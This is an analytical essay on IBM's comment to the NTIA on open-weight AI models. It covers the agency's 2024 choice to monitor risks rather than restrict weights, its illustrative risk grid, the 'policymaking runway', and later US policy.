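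Even closed weights may not protect that lead completely. In July 2026 the Trump administration accused Moonshot of using "covert" methods to build Kimi K3 by drawing on Anthropic's closed model Fable, according to ABC News' *Cheaper, open and intelligent* (2026), an Associated Press story. American politicians and companies have accused Chinese start-ups more generally of distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's outputs. Beijing calls the claims groundless. If they are true, a rival can copy some of a model's abilities through paid access, without having the weights.

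## What IBM asked for and what the NTIA decided

According to second-hand accounts, IBM asked the government in its 2024 comment to preserve and prioritise the benefits of open innovation, and it may not have proposed any specific rule on weights. The Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, wanted the government to keep the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available. The NTIA considered three options: restrict weights, monitor the risks and stay ready to act, or accept and promote openness.

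### The three options

The NTIA considered restrictions including bans on publishing certain weights, export controls, compulsory staged release, and official review of a model's licence before release. It accepted that such rules might make it harder to design a biological weapon with a model trained on biological data, and might keep rival countries from building on the models. But it expected them to slow safety research and push investment and talent towards more permissive countries, and the rules would not affect models released abroad.

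The Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, also raised a constitutional objection. It told the agency that people who publish weights have a protected free speech interest because weights communicate information to a computer. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein had argued in April 2024 that the First Amendment gives no general right to distribute weights. The NTIA did not settle the matter.

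These objections apply most strongly to broad restrictions. The NTIA conceded that restrictions on particular classes of models might have fewer drawbacks, and the Center for AI Policy had asked only about high-risk models.

The government could promote openness by leaving developers alone or by helping them through subsidies and government purchasing. This approach would burden developers least, but the NTIA thought it would leave the government less able to understand risks as they emerged. Monitoring would keep the benefits of open weights while officials learned more. Its drawbacks were the cost to the government, the burden on small companies, and the risk of exposing trade secrets through compulsory disclosure.

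IBM's request fits somewhere between monitoring and promotion. The government could "preserve" the benefits of openness with either approach, but "prioritising" them sounds more like promotion.

### The decision of 30 July 2024

The NTIA chose monitoring. It found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were appropriate at the time or "that restrictions will never be appropriate in the future". It also admitted that the government could not yet monitor many of the risks or respond to them effectively, so much of its recommendation was about building that capacity, in three steps.

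The NTIA wanted the government to begin by collecting evidence. The government would encourage audits of AI models and require them where appropriate and where it had the authority. The NTIA wanted compulsory audits for certain closed models, especially those more capable than any advanced open-weight model, because open-weight models will probably have similar capabilities later. It also wanted criteria for deciding which models to test before developers published their weights, with public results where possible. For each risk, officials would maintain a set of indicators, a threshold for each and a list of possible responses.

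Officials would then compare the indicators with the thresholds. The NTIA warned against judging models by size alone and listed ten factors to consider, including training data, computing power, number of users and performance on particular tasks. The thresholds were also meant to reflect the benefits of open weights and the difficulty of enforcing a restriction.

The government would consider acting if the marginal risks substantially outweighed the marginal benefits. It might stop public access to a model altogether, allow access only to hosted versions, or order hosting sites not to carry the weights. It might also leave the weights unrestricted and take other measures, such as improving email filters against phishing or controlling dangerous materials. The NTIA mentioned export law and new legislation as possible legal bases but did not examine them in detail.

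### Working through the decision grid

An appendix to the NTIA's report illustrates the process with the risk that AI helps someone make a weapon. Officials would establish how much training a person needs to make the weapon with AI's help, and how easily that person can get the materials. Each combination has its own set of possible responses:

| Source of materials | Average person | Specialised bachelor's degree or hobbyist | Specialised master's degree | Specialised doctorate |
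|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local shop or Internet search | W, M or F | W, M or F | W, M or F | M or F |
| Specialty supplier, no legal restrictions | W, M or F | W, M or F | W or M | M |
| Specialty supplier, light legal burden | W, M or F | W, M or F | W or M | Nothing |
| Specialty supplier, heavy regulation | W | W | Nothing | Nothing |

W means restricting the weights of certain open models and access to certain closed models. M means restricting materials. F means adding security controls when customers fine-tune closed models through an API.

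Suppose tests show that a new model enables someone with a specialised master's degree to make a weapon from materials that a specialty supplier sells without legal restrictions. The agency can choose W or M. If it chooses M and requires both sellers and buyers to have licences, the case moves down to the row for heavy regulation, where no further action is necessary and developers can keep publishing weights.

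If a later model enabled a hobbyist to make the same weapon, W would be the only response left, because the materials are already heavily regulated. IBM's preference for openness and the NTIA's method lead to the same result for the earlier model but could lead to different results for the later one.

The NTIA meant the grid as an illustration and did not recommend these thresholds. One weakness is that the grid leaves out marginal risk. It covers whom AI enables, but not whether open weights enable more people than closed models or a search engine would. Officials would have to make that comparison separately before restricting anything.

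### Who has to prove what

IBM argued in 2025 that conclusions about managing the risks of open weights were premature because the evidence was poor. Other businesses had told the NTIA much the same. According to the Open Source Initiative, the US Chamber of Commerce wanted decisions based on "sound science and not unsubstantiated concerns", and the International Center for Law & Economics wanted no intervention without solid evidence.

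The NTIA partly agreed, saying that restrictions on access should require significant evidence of risk. But it warned that such evidence might appear only after a developer had released a dangerous model, when nobody could recall the weights. A lack of evidence is much more reassuring when researchers have run tests that would probably have found the danger than when nobody has looked or the model does not exist yet.

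Whether testing a model before publishing its weights is worth the delay depends partly on how likely the weights are to enable a serious attack. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose publishing the weights would be worth $100 million a month to users and testing would delay release by three months, at a cost of $300 million. If there is a 1 in 200 chance that the weights would enable an attack causing $200 billion of damage, the expected damage is $1 billion. Tests that catch half of such cases would save $500 million, which is more than the delay costs. If the chance is only 1 in 1,000, the tests would save $100 million, which is less than the delay costs. Nobody in 2024 had good estimates of the real numbers, and requiring proof of harm before acting amounts to assuming that the chance is low.

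IBM does have a good reply to proposals for a ban. A ban would also have serious drawbacks, and the NTIA pointed out that prohibiting release would keep researchers from gathering the evidence needed to judge whether the ban was justified. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which took biological risks very seriously, asked the government in 2024 only to prepare export controls on models in case they became necessary, which is close to what the NTIA recommended.

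IBM's argument is much weaker against testing before release, because tests would supply the evidence that IBM says is missing. IBM's 2025 opposition to mandatory third-party audits makes its position harder to defend. IBM could answer that voluntary tests also produce evidence, as OpenAI's did for gpt-oss, but a developer can decline to run them or keep the results private.

### The policymaking runway

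The NTIA's answer to the problem of late evidence was to watch closed models. It used the term "policymaking runway" for the time between when a capability appears in leading closed models and when it appears in open-weight ones. If a closed model turns out to have a dangerous capability, officials have that long to act before anyone can download a model with the same capability.

Commenters disagreed about the length of the runway in 2024:

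- The Center for AI Policy compared benchmark scores and estimated about 1.5 years.
- Unlearn.AI, a company that uses AI in clinical trials, estimated six months to a year for open models to match OpenAI's.
- Stability AI, which makes open image generators, said the gap had shrunk from about 28 months for GPT-2 to about eight for GPT-3.5.
- Meta said nobody could give a general estimate, because too many variables were involved.

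EleutherAI also thought prediction was unreliable, because open models depend on funding that a few wealthy backers can withdraw. Withers suggested that rising costs and greater secrecy might lengthen the lag, but that does not seem to have happened by the following year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models were about three months behind the state of the art on average. The estimates use different methods, so they do not show exactly how much the lag shortened.

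Even six months is a short time for a government to act. The NTIA's report came out nine months after President Biden ordered it, and it only made recommendations. If officials had only three months, they would need to have chosen their thresholds, prepared their responses and established their legal authority before the dangerous capability appeared.

An average lag can also mislead, because an open model may match a closed one on general benchmarks but be worse at hacking or biology, or may have been fine-tuned to be better at one of them. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. A three-month lag would put an open-weight equivalent in July 2026, and an 18-month lag would put it in October 2027. Predicting the date requires knowing how long open models take to match that particular ability, which none of these estimates measures.

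### What IBM got, and whether its comment mattered

The NTIA left developers free to publish weights, which was the result IBM most needed. It also recommended supporting openness through research funding, possible subsidies for open models and international diplomacy. It wanted outside researchers to have access to certain closed models, which would provide some of the "deep access" that IBM considered necessary for proper evaluation.

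The NTIA did not give openness the unconditional priority that IBM seems to have wanted. It kept the option of restricting future weights, and it favoured compulsory audits where appropriate. The known parts of IBM's 2024 comment do not show whether IBM objected to either at the time.

The NTIA cites IBM's comment in four of its 286 endnotes, RAND's in at least nine and the Center for Democracy & Technology's in at least twelve. It quotes IBM on lower barriers to entry in a note to a passage about the limits of open weights. The note introduces IBM with "Cf.", which signals a comparison and is weaker than a direct citation of support. The quotation about deep access supports a more favourable point, that open weights can help research into safe and trustworthy AI.

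The other two citations are in the discussion of monitoring, the option that the NTIA chose. IBM is the only source cited in that discussion on cooperation between agencies and between countries. The citations show that someone at the NTIA read the comment and found it useful, but not that IBM changed anyone's mind. RAND also called for coordination with foreign partners, and many other commenters opposed restrictions. Stronger evidence of influence would be an early draft that changed after IBM's comment arrived, or a distinctive IBM proposal that the agency adopted.

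### US policy after the report

The AI Alliance welcomed the NTIA's decision and quoted the agency's commitment to monitoring and its rejection of immediate restrictions. Darío Gil responded for IBM by calling for faster investment in open-source AI. In September 2025, he became the Energy Department's under secretary for science. The NTIA had mentioned that department's plans to use its supercomputers to assess the risks of dual-use models.

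In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration announced export controls on the weights of the most powerful closed models but exempted open-weight ones. The Trump administration said in May that it would rescind the rule.

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. The NTIA's recommendations were not binding, so there was nothing in them to repeal. But the order had provided for developers of certain powerful models to give the government the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model behave dangerously. The NTIA had counted this reporting among the government's main steps towards better evidence, and the revocation removed the basis for it.

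The new administration then asked the public what should go into a national AI Action Plan. It published more than 10,000 comments, many favouring open-source AI, according to Washington Technology's *National AI Action plan should expand open-source offerings, respondents say* (2025). In its submission, IBM (2025) cited the NTIA's report, in which the agency had deliberately kept restrictions available, and called AI advances from open source "a critical cornerstone of modern American economic competitiveness".

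The administration's plan, published in July 2025, encouraged open-source and open-weight models and left developers to decide whether to release them. It also told the NTIA, which had recommended monitoring open-weight models for danger, to bring companies and others together to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt open models.

The plan kept some monitoring. The NTIA had expected the US AI Safety Institute to test leading models before and after release. The institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, and the plan told it to evaluate advanced models for national security risks. But the plan didn't set thresholds at which the government would consider restricting weights, or list responses for officials to prepare in advance. In this respect, the plan is closer to IBM's position than the NTIA's recommendation was.

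Restricting weights would also achieve less now than it would have in 2024, because Chinese developers now lead in open-weight models and an American ban would not stop them. The NTIA thought that the effect of any restriction would depend heavily on agreement between countries.
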